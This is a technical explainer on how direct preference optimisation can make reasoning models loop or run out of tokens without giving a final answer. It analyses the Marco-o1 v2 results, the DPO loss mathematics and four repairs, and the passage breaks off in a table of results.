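# Why preference optimisation can make reasoning models produce overlong outputs and fail to give final answers

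## How preference optimisation works and how a reasoning model can end without an answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Developers usually apply it late in training, after the model has learned to imitate good responses. In reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, DPO has sometimes made outputs much longer and left many of them without a final answer. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Marco-o1 v2* that an 8-billion-parameter model answered nearly every prompt on several tests before DPO and very few afterwards.

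### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, appends it and repeats. It either always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens.

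A reasoning model outputs a reasoning trace and then a final answer. Many models put a marker before the trace and another after it, and the text after the closing marker is the answer. The model then outputs an end token, a special token that makes the software stop generating. The model predicts the closing marker and the end token the same way it predicts any other token. It ends the trace only when it chooses the closing marker over every other possible next token, including another "Wait", and it later has to choose the end token in the same way.

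A token budget limits how many tokens the model can generate before the software cuts it off. The budget usually covers both the reasoning trace and the answer, so a long trace can leave no room for an answer. The evaluations in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, allow 32,768 tokens per response and remove the trace before scoring, so a correct answer that appears only in the trace gets no credit. Some developers intervene before the budget runs out. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes stopping the trace at a chosen length and inserting a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must come now. The model then writes its answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

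### Four ways to lack an answer

The no-answer rate is the share of responses from which a grader cannot extract a final answer in the required format. It combines at least four different cases.

The most benign failure is a response that runs out of tokens while still making progress. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. With a budget of 256 tokens, 98.6% of responses hit the limit, and the few that finished were all correct. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The model could solve the problems but needed more tokens, and at 2,048 it matched the accuracy of the same model answering without a reasoning trace.

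Raising the output limit does not help a model stuck in a repetition loop, where it repeats the same words or doubts without making progress. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if a run of about 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. On problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter student model looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for the larger teacher whose traces it was trained to imitate. They suggest that imitation could cause this. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and repeats earlier work 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it gives each of the five a 14% probability. Repeating earlier work, still at 30%, is then its most probable move, so under greedy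 decoding the student makes it again and again. Such loops can occur without preference training, so a high loop rate after DPO is only weak evidence that DPO caused it, unless the same model's loop rate was measured before DPO.

Counting repeated words also catches loops rather late. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat in wording, typically when the model is stuck and keeps writing "But" and "Wait". On 700 problems they designed to provoke loops, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell into loops of repeated statements 45% of the time, while none of the ordinary instruction-following models they tested reached 3%.

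A model can also reach an answer but fail to close its reasoning. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical model 434 case descriptions and 3,000 tokens for each. It returned no acceptable answer in 94 cases, but in 75 of those the unfinished trace already stated a diagnosis. When they made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75. The grader accepted 41 of the 75 stated diagnoses as correct. Only eight of the 102 cases with no answer at 2,000 tokens had one by 3,000. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which on some prompts never produced the marker that closes the reasoning and continued until a cap stopped them. The report's tentative explanation is that models this small had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

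Unclosed reasoning and loops overlap because a looping model rarely closes its trace, but either can occur without the other. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, point out that generation can end before the trace is closed without reaching the token limit. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) documents models that close the trace but keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer until they reach the token limit, sometimes in a "Wait, let me continue" loop.

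The remaining possibility is that the model finished properly but the grader failed to extract its answer. The model may have written out the text of an option when the grader required the letter, or put the letter inside typesetting commands that the grader's search pattern does not match. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, scored the same five reasoning models with five extraction rules and found that the choice of rule changed even the models' ranking. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B outscored Qwen3-32B. Asking each model to restate its answer after the prompt "Answer:" raised Qwen3-32B from 82.1% under its best rule to 87.1%, and the three Qwen3 models then ranked in order of size. In the same experiment, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs had not closed their reasoning by 4,096 tokens, mostly because of repetition.

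Few evaluations distinguish these cases, though some recent ones do. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese financial certification exams, separately records responses that hit the token limit, break the answer format or are wrongly marked down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) sorts 697 incorrect traces from a counting task. In 140 of them, the model re-checked its count until the budget ran out, and in 55 it computed an answer that never appeared in the visible output. Most work on DPO reports less detail. Yin and colleagues, for instance, count responses with no answer "in the specified format", a definition that covers all four failures. Output length helps a little to distinguish them, because a pure formatting failure should not make responses longer.

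### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate given responses token by token. They then freeze a copy of the resulting model. DPO measures every change against this copy, called the reference model.

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$. The model in training has parameters $\theta$ and gives the response a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$; the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

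$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. In a reasoning model $T$ often runs into the thousands, and the closing marker and the end token contribute one term each. (The sum is also where length sensitivity comes from, the dependence of the DPO update on how many tokens the two responses have.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. There is some reward $r(x,y)$ that measures how good a response is, and the aim is a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

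$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over those same responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Beta ($\beta$) is the price of straying, so a larger beta holds the model closer to the reference. This problem has an exact solution:

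$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, scale it up or down according to the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. So Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

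$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now bring in the preferences. Call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for winner and loser). A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the preference probability, and the loss for one pair is

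$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \quad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The two deltas are log-ratios, since a difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Each is positive if the response has become more likely than under the reference model, and negative if less likely. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs.

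With beta at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the loss starts at $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693, because the model and the reference are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If the chosen response later has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.474. The chosen response is then about seven times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely, which is how most people picture DPO working.

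Now suppose the log-ratios are −10 and −15. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 15) = 0.5 again, so the loss is still 0.474. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected one over three million times less likely. When the chosen response becomes less likely but still gains on the rejected one, this is called likelihood displacement. In a long trace, it can result from a small change per token. A log-ratio of −10 spread evenly over 10,000 tokens lowers the probability of each token by about 0.1%.

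Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the lost probability moves to responses outside the pair. The loss for that pair does not depend on which ones. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) makes the related criticism that standard DPO's objective leaves out even the response the reference model would produce under greedy decoding. Some of the lost probability could go to an endless trace, but the formula does not imply that it will, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

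DPO scales its update on each pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l))$, which shrinks as the margin $\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ grows, from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one without this weighting. On a summarisation task, it produced a few words of English followed by "when when when when" repeated over many lines. They attributed this to lowering probabilities without constraint. DPO's weighting prevents this extreme form of collapse, but it depends only on the margin, so it is the same when $\Delta_w = -10$ and $\Delta_l = -15$ as when $\Delta_w = +2$ and $\Delta_l = -3$.

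### Why developers use it on reasoning models, and where the pairs come from

DPO's main attraction is that it takes less compute than online reinforcement learning, which has the model write new responses throughout training. For a reasoning model, each of those responses can run to thousands of tokens. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and needs no sampling during training. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives this and the simpler set-up as the reasons for choosing DPO. The drawback is that the model doesn't generate responses during training, so a growing tendency not to stop will show up only when somebody runs the model.

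DPO can also improve a model with data that no longer helps in SFT. The Olmo 3 team found that more SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made their own model worse, but that the same kind of trace became useful when paired with a poor one for DPO. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model. SFT on traces from a weak 7-billion-parameter model hurt it, while DPO with those traces as chosen and traces from an even weaker model as rejected helped.

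Preference pairs for reasoning tasks usually combine a solution that reaches the correct answer with one that does not. Tian and colleagues, for example, took the best and worst of several DeepSeek-R1 responses to each question and required that the worst fail verification. Correctness may matter less than this practice suggests. Lee and colleagues trained on all four combinations of correct and incorrect responses, including pairs with the wrong answer as chosen and the right one as rejected. Every combination beat the starting model on maths, scoring between 71.9% and 73.0% against roughly 71.1%. Much of what the model learns from such pairs concerns how the traces are written, possibly including their length.

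Pairs also differ in which model wrote the responses. Own-model traces come from the model being trained, which is the set-up Rafailov and colleagues had in mind. *OffSeeker* (2026) follows it for a research agent. The SFT model attempts each task several times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the developers keep about 21,000 pairs in which the chosen attempt scored strictly higher. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that developers can generate such traces in one batch before training starts, which keeps the cost down. Other-model traces come from one or two different models. Olmo 3, for example, uses Qwen3-32B for the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected one. The formula permits this because DPO does not rely on how the samples were generated, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) observes.

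Whether the responses come from the model being trained or from another model could matter a good deal if the trained model fails to stop. If the rejected responses include its own unfinished traces, DPO trains directly against failing to stop. If another model wrote both responses and both finish properly, the pair contains no example of this failure. The end token then appears once in the chosen response, where training pushes its probability up, and once in the rejected response, where training pushes it down.

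## Marco-o1 v2: an 8B model that stopped giving answers after DPO

Marco-o1 is a series of open reasoning models from Alibaba's international commerce division. According to the project's home page, *Marco-o1* (Alibaba, 2024), the team released version 2 on 14 February 2025, after training it on data they had built themselves and then applying DPO. Yin and colleagues report in their paper on the model that after plain DPO it stopped answering most instruction-following prompts.

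### Building the training pairs

Yin and colleagues wanted an alternative to distillation, in which a small model learns long reasoning by imitating the traces of a large reasoning model. They had tried distillation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on Sky-T1, a dataset of traces from the reasoning model QwQ. The fine-tuned Llama model did worse on every benchmark they ran, and its score on English instruction following fell from 76.2% to 31.6%.

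Yin and colleagues generate their own data with two large models that are not reasoning models, guided by Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of partial solutions, favouring branches that have scored well but also exploring some it has hardly tried. Each node is one reasoning step with a set role, such as splitting off a sub-task, proposing a hypothesis or double-checking. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the ordinary thinking steps. When a branch reaches an answer, a rule-based check tests whether it is right. If it is wrong, the search goes back to an earlier node and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a reflection, prompted with "Let's check the result. Wait! something is wrong, let's think again." They switch models because a model that checks its own work may repeat the same mistake. The process continues until the answer is right or the search reaches a limit.

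For SFT, the researchers kept paths that end in the right answer. For DPO, they used one of these paths as the chosen response and, as the rejected response, a path to a wrong answer that shares as little of the chosen response's opening as possible.

One of the paper's examples shows what a preference pair could look like. The problem is to find the sum of all ordered pairs of positive integers (x, y) with x + y = 5. The correct path splits off a sub-task, proposes that x runs from 1 to 4, lists the four pairs and ends with the answer 20. A rejected path (invented here for illustration) might begin similarly but treat pairs such as (1, 4) and (4, 1) as the same, and end with 10.

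Both paths in each pair reach an answer, so DPO had no unfinished response to train against. Both also come from other models, although SFT had already trained the 8B model to imitate such text. The pairs probably lean towards hard or unfamiliar questions, since the large models got many common questions right every time, so those questions had no wrong path to use. Yin and colleagues do not report whether the chosen paths were longer or shorter than the rejected ones.

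During the search, an outside check decides whether the reasoning ends or continues. The trained model has no such check and must judge from the text alone when to stop. This difference could also affect stopping, though the paper does not discuss it.

### Results before and after DPO

SFT on the tree-search data improved the 8B model on all seven scores. The largest gain was in instruction following in languages other than English and Chinese, which rose from 67.1% to 79.1%. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are maths tests of increasing difficulty. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. The instruction-following scores come from Multi-IF, a set of three-turn conversations in eight languages. Yin and colleagues then applied DPO and ran the same tests again.

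| Benchmark | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | No answer after SFT | No answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.4% | 86.2% | 0.23% | 6.37% |
| MATH | 51.4% | 41.8% | 5.40% | 31.80% |
| AIME | 15.0% | 8.3% | 30.00% | 55.00% |
| Blocksworld | 12.4% | 2.0% | 1.80% | 93.60% |
| Instructions, Chinese | 69.2% | 5.7% | 0.77% | 91.54% |
| Instructions, English | 76.6% | 6.3% | 1.69% | 90.93% |
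| Instructions, other languages | 79.1% | 6.7% | 1.08% | 92.22% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell by only about a point after DPO, but the number of problems left without an answer rose from 3 in every 1,300 to more than 80. Someone who tested only on GSM8K and checked only accuracy might have thought the DPO run was fine.

Yin and colleagues put the damage down to a significant increase in output length. They give no average lengths, but the table allows a rough inference. Suppose that every missing answer is a response that ran into the token budget. On Chinese instruction following, more than 99% of responses fitted the budget before DPO and fewer than 9% did afterwards. The typical response after DPO must then have been longer than 99% of the responses before it. That is a large shift, whatever the budget was. (Formatting failures could explain part of the gap.)

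### Fewer answers or worse answers

If an item with no answer scores zero, then accuracy equals the share of items answered multiplied by the accuracy on those items. Dividing the reported accuracy by the share answered therefore recovers the accuracy on answered items. For MATH this gives

$$\text{before DPO: } \frac{51.4}{100-5.4} \approx 54\% \qquad\qquad \text{after DPO: } \frac{41.8}{100-31.8} \approx 61\%$$

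These figures, and those in the next table, are calculations from the published results. Yin and colleagues do not report them.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on answered items, after SFT | Accuracy on answered items, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88% | 92% |
| MATH | 54% | 61% |
| AIME | 21% | 18% |
| Blocksworld | 13% | 31% |
| Instructions, Chinese | 70% | 67% |
| Instructions, English | 78% | 69% |
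| Instructions, other languages | 80% | 86% |

The assumption that unanswered items score zero is easy to accept for maths, where a missing answer cannot match the key. It is less obvious for instruction following, because a trace that never ends could still obey an instruction to avoid some word. The results are consistent with the assumption, since accuracy after DPO is lower than the share of items answered on every benchmark. It could not be higher if unanswered items scored zero.

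When the model did answer after DPO, it answered about as well as before. Missing answers are enough to explain the drop in accuracy on Chinese instruction following. If DPO had changed only how many responses finished, and those that finished were a random sample, accuracy would have fallen from 69.2% to 5.9%, close to the actual 5.7%.

Accuracy on the MATH problems that the model answered may have risen after DPO because those problems were easier, though DPO may also have made the model better at maths. Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and a model gets 80% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones right whenever it answers. If it answers all 100, it gets 54% right. If it finishes only 80% of the easy problems and half of the hard ones, it answers 68 and gets about 41 of them right, which is 61%. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the MATH results, even though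 the model's ability to solve either kind of problem stays the same.

Independent evidence indicates that harder problems are more likely to go unfinished. Pipis and colleagues took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of four AIME papers and compared how often models looped on them under greedy decoding. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. Most of the other models they tested also looped more often on the hard problems.

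The counts on MATH fit this too. Converting the percentages to counts out of 500 problems shows that correct answers fell from 257 to 209 after DPO and wrong answers from 216 to 132, net drops of about a fifth and almost two fifths. This could happen if the model stopped finishing problems it would have got wrong anyway, or if it stopped finishing at random and also got somewhat better at maths. Distinguishing these explanations would require results for each problem, to see how the SFT model did on those that no longer got an answer after DPO.

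Outside maths, the figures after DPO rest on very few responses. Every no-answer rate that Yin and colleagues report for Chinese is a multiple of 1/260, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the test had 260 items. If so, the 67% describes only 22 answered items, and a difference of ten points either way could easily be chance. Similar arithmetic suggests that there were 500 Blocksworld problems, and that after DPO the model answered 32 of them and got 10 right. The apparent rise from 13% to 31% is therefore poor evidence that DPO improved the model's planning, especially since those 32 problems were probably not typical.

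### Formalistic long-time thinking

Yin and colleagues call the faulty outputs "formalistic long-time thinking". They mean that a small model copies the style of a large model's reasoning, including its doubts and double-checks, without having learned the logic that makes those steps useful. They give three examples, each a different type of failure.

The first, which they label content repetition, comes from a maths problem. Five men and nine women stand in random order around a circle, and the task is to find the probability that every man stands opposite a woman. The model correctly works out that there are 13! circular arrangements. It then starts to reconsider whether rotations count as different, and repeats the phrase "the positions are considered up to" until the output breaks off.

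In the example of over-reflection, a user wants to tell people that their major is computer science without using the words "computer" or "science". The model has all it needs early on (designing software, processing information, algorithms), but it continues with "Alternatively", "Or, I might" and "I think another way", proposing more angles without settling on one. The last type, instruction failure, appears in a request to translate a short Chinese greeting. The model gives a passable English version in its first line, then writes "Wait, that's not correct" and keeps drafting near-identical versions without ever giving one as its final answer.

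In the second and third outputs, the model had already produced something close to an acceptable answer, so it mainly failed to stop. Only the first output repeats the same words. Yin and colleagues do not count how often each type occurs. They attribute the three outputs to "distilled reasoning models" in general and do not say whether those models had been through DPO.

Their explanation has some support from work on SFT. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained nine models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on maths traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. With only 8,000 traces, the share of responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% in the Qwen models. In two of these models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. Accuracy dropped at the same time. With more traces, the models' responses became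 shorter and more accurate, though the two smallest models never regained their original accuracy. Luo and colleagues suspect that models copy the surface of long reasoning before they learn its structure, which is close to Yin and colleagues' explanation.

A small test by Pipis and colleagues also suggests that the weakness lies in the student. Their student model got stuck on an AIME problem, repeating one fact about how to form a word. They cut its text just before the final loop and gave it to the larger teacher model, which made substantial progress from there, also under greedy decoding.

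None of this explains why the problem appeared at the DPO stage. Luo and colleagues used no DPO in these experiments, and the drop in accuracy they found came with SFT. Marco-o1 v2 improved with SFT, after which nearly all of its instruction-following responses contained an answer. Its training data certainly included plenty of checking and second thoughts, which the tree search supplied from templates. Imitation can explain how the model learned this habit, but something about the DPO run then made it dominant. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model forgot part of what it had learned in SFT when the training objective changed.

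### A fault that partly predated DPO

On AIME, the SFT model already gave no answer to 18 of the 60 problems (30%), and after DPO this rose to 33. DPO amplified an existing fault here and, to a lesser degree, on MATH, where the SFT model had given no answer to 27 of 500 problems. A Cantonese model, CantoneseLLM v2, also fell into repetition loops after SFT alone.

Amplification describes the other results less well. The SFT model left fewer than 2% of Blocksworld and instruction-following items unanswered, yet DPO did the most harm on these tests. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, AIME would have had the highest no-answer rate after DPO, but its rate was far below the 91% for English instruction following. A fault that appears only on hard problems after SFT can evidently spread after DPO to requests as simple as rewording a sentence.

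It is unclear why maths held up better. Maths problems may have a clearer stopping point, because the calculation ends in a number, whereas a description can always be rephrased. That would fit the over-reflection example. It fits Blocksworld less well, because a plan there either reaches the goal or does not. However, the model solved only 12% of Blocksworld problems after SFT, so it may rarely have produced a plan that passed its own checks. The mix of DPO data could also matter. Yin and colleagues used maths, planning and instruction-following tasks but do not report how many pairs came from each.

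### How much weight the experiment can bear

The drop in instruction following is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The AIME evidence is weaker. The rise from 18 to 33 unanswered problems is probably not due to chance, but correct answers fell only from nine to five, and a different set of 60 problems could easily have shown no fall.

Chance in the training itself could also have affected the results. Yin and colleagues tried their SFT data on four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, but ran DPO on only one, Llama-3.1-8B. They report a single result for each stage, with no repeats using different random seeds. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a second run with the same settings would collapse to the same extent, or whether a Qwen model would collapse at all.

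The March 2025 version of *Towards Widening The Distillation Bottleneck for Reasoning Models* and its May 2025 revision contain the same figures for this experiment. Neither gives the token budget, the number of preference pairs, beta or the sampling temperature, all of which affect how to read the result. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, many of the missing answers might have appeared if the model had been allowed to continue; with 32,000, most of the responses would have been close to endless. A very small beta would have let the model drift far from the reference model, making the collapse less surprising and perhaps easy to avoid. Temperature matters because Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

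Yin and colleagues also report two conflicting no-answer rates for Blocksworld planning, without explaining the difference. One table gives 93.6%, while a separate test of how the length of the chosen traces affects DPO gives 6.4%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which may be a coincidence, or one of the tables may mistakenly show the share answered. This discrepancy does not affect the instruction-following results, where no-answer rates rose above 90% in all three language groups after DPO and accuracy fell below 7%. When Yin and colleagues added a set of repairs to the same DPO recipe, both figures returned to roughly their earlier levels.

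## Four repairs tried on Marco-o1 v2 and what they say about the cause

Yin and colleagues offer three explanations for the collapse. Long traces in the DPO pairs may teach the model to write long outputs, the model may forget what it learned in SFT, and training may be partly wasted on the opening that both responses share. They made four changes to the DPO run to counter these problems, adding one at a time and keeping the earlier ones. The table gives the no-answer rate at each stage.

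| Benchmark | SFT | Plain DPO | + shorter chosen traces | + conservative DPO | + SFT term | + prefix mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.23% | 6.37% | 5.08% | 3.71% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| MATH | 5.40% | 31.80% | 46.40% | 15.00% | 8.60% | 5.80% |
| AIME | 30.00% | 55.00% | 65.00% | 45.00% | 31.67% | 38.33% |
| Blocksworld | 1.80% | 93.60% | 44.60% | 47.40% | 9.00% | 10.20% |
| Instructions, Chinese | 0.77% | 91.54% | 30.77% | 11.15% | 1.15% | 1.15% |
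| Instructions, English | 1.69% | 90.93% | 44.73% | 15.61% | 1.90% | 1.90% |
| Instructions, other languages | 1.08% | 92.22% | 45.28% | 15.40% | 2.22% | 1.36% |

On Blocksworld, the recovery came with the shorter traces and the SFT term. On MATH, the shorter traces made things worse, and conservative DPO brought the largest drop.

### Shorter chosen traces

The tree search often finds several correct paths for one problem. Yin and colleagues propose using the longest path for SFT and the shortest as the chosen response in DPO. In their preliminary runs, length had made no such difference in SFT.

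The reasoning rests on length sensitivity. A log-ratio adds up over tokens, so if training makes every token of the chosen trace 0.1% more likely, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of about +1 and one of 4,000 tokens about +4. The same small change per token lowers the loss much more when the chosen trace is long, so long chosen traces have more influence on training. A long rejected trace pushes the model away from that particular text, but the model may just move to some other long text. (Length-desensitised DPO, which the paper cites, changes the loss instead of the data to deal with this.)

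The results for planning and instruction following fit this account. Missing answers fell by two thirds on Chinese instruction following and by about half in the other two language groups and on Blocksworld. The maths results don't fit it. On MATH, the number of unanswered problems rose from 159 to 232 out of 500 and accuracy fell from 41.8% to 28.0%. On AIME, unanswered problems rose from 33 to 39 out of 60. If length bias were the only cause, shorter chosen traces should have helped here too. Perhaps the rejected traces for hard maths problems were long, so that with a short chosen trace DPO lowered the probability of far more tokens than it raised. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the lengths of the rejected traces.

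Yin and colleagues compared long, middle and short chosen traces in a separate experiment. The last column repeats the figures for shorter traces from the table above.

| Benchmark | Long | Middle | Short | Shorter traces in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.38% | 5.08% | 5.08% | 5.08% |
| MATH | 28.40% | 20.60% | 16.20% | 46.40% |
| AIME | 51.66% | 50.00% | 60.00% | 65.00% |
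| Blocksworld | 6.40% | 6.40% | 6.20% | 44.60% |
| Instructions, Chinese | 32.30% | 4.23% | 1.9% | 30.77% |
| Instructions, English | 22.36% | 3.80% | 4.00% | 44.73% |
| Instructions, other languages | 18.69% | 1.70% | 1.59% | 45.28% |

The caption refers only to the effect of trace length on "model performance", which would normally mean accuracy. The numbers are more likely to be no-answer rates, because the accompanying text discusses "ineffective outputs" and 5% accuracy on GSM8K would be implausibly low for this model.

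Even on that reading, the MATH figure for short traces (16.2%) does not match the 46.4% in the main experiment, though both seem to describe the same change. Only the GSM8K figures match. On MATH, shorter traces also helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

The two experiments must have differed in something besides trace length. Even with the long traces, the model left only 32% of the Chinese prompts unanswered, compared with 92% after plain DPO in the main experiment. One of the experiments may already have included some of the other repairs, but the paper doesn't say so. In both experiments, shorter chosen traces helped with instruction following but not on AIME.

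### Conservative DPO

Preference labels are sometimes wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a version in 2023 that assumes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped. Write $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ for the scaled margin. The conservative DPO loss for one pair is

$$L_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, slightly reduced. The second is the loss the pair would have if the rejected response were the better one, and it grows as the model favours the chosen response more strongly. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the weight on each update is the plain DPO weight minus $\varepsilon$, or $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$.

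Take one pair with beta and $\varepsilon$ both at 0.1 (Yin and colleagues report neither) and let the margin grow.

| Gap between log-ratios | Margin $m$ | DPO loss | DPO weight | Conservative loss | Conservative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 0.524 | 0.28 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.418 | −0.08 |

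Under plain DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so training keeps pushing them apart. Under conservative DPO, training stops widening the gap when it reaches about 22. Beyond that, the weight is negative and training pulls the responses back together. A long pair reaches this limit quickly. If both traces have 2,000 tokens, a gap of 22 needs an average change of only about half a percent in each token's probability.

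The limit depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. Log-ratios of +10 and −12 reach it, but so do −10 and −32, where the chosen response has lost most of its probability. Conservative DPO can therefore stop further likelihood displacement on a well-separated pair, but it doesn't make the chosen response more likely.

Adding it cut the number of unanswered MATH problems from 232 to 75 and reduced missing answers on instruction following by about two thirds. I doubt that wrong labels were the reason, since the rule-based check on final answers should have left few labels swapped. More likely, the weaker push kept the model closer to its SFT state.

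Weakening the preference optimisation can also reduce its benefit. In a dialogue test by Chowdhury and colleagues, conservative DPO ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) improved a Llama-2-7B model's win rate by 39%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

Limiting the push on well-separated pairs did not fix whatever still kept the model from finishing its Blocksworld plans. Unanswered problems went from 223 to 237 out of 500, a difference small enough to be chance, and accuracy fell from 6.8% to 4.4%.

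### An added SFT term

The third change adds an imitation loss to the preference loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SFT term, and $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is now the conservative version. The formula for $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual one, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response, but Yin and colleagues don't specify which responses their term covers.

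The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so it is the same for +2 (chosen) and −3 (rejected) as for −10 and −15. With the SFT term, the loss is $12\alpha$ higher in the second case. The chosen response also ends properly, so the term directly trains the model to close its reasoning and produce the end token. However, the term does not weaken the push to lower the rejected response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) derives from the combined loss that the gradient with respect to that probability is the same with or without the term.

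Only this change was followed by a clear drop in the no-answer rate on all seven benchmarks. The rate fell from 47.4% to 9.0% on Blocksworld and from 15.6% to 1.9% on English instruction following. The model answered 457 MATH problems instead of 425, but the number of correct answers did not change, so accuracy stayed at 48.6%. This is what we would expect if the model could not solve most of the problems it had previously left unfinished.

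The team then varied $\alpha$. These are the no-answer rates, where a weight of 0 means conservative DPO without the SFT term.

| Benchmark | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.71% | 0.53% | 0.38% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| MATH | 15.00% | 10.20% | 8.60% | 0.08% | 9.00% |
| AIME | 45.00% | 35.00% | 31.67% | 36.67% | 31.67% |
| Blocksworld | 47.40% | 12.80% | 9.00% | 6.40% | 7.40% |
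| Instructions, Chinese | 11.15% | 2.31% | 1.15% | 3.46% | 0.77% |
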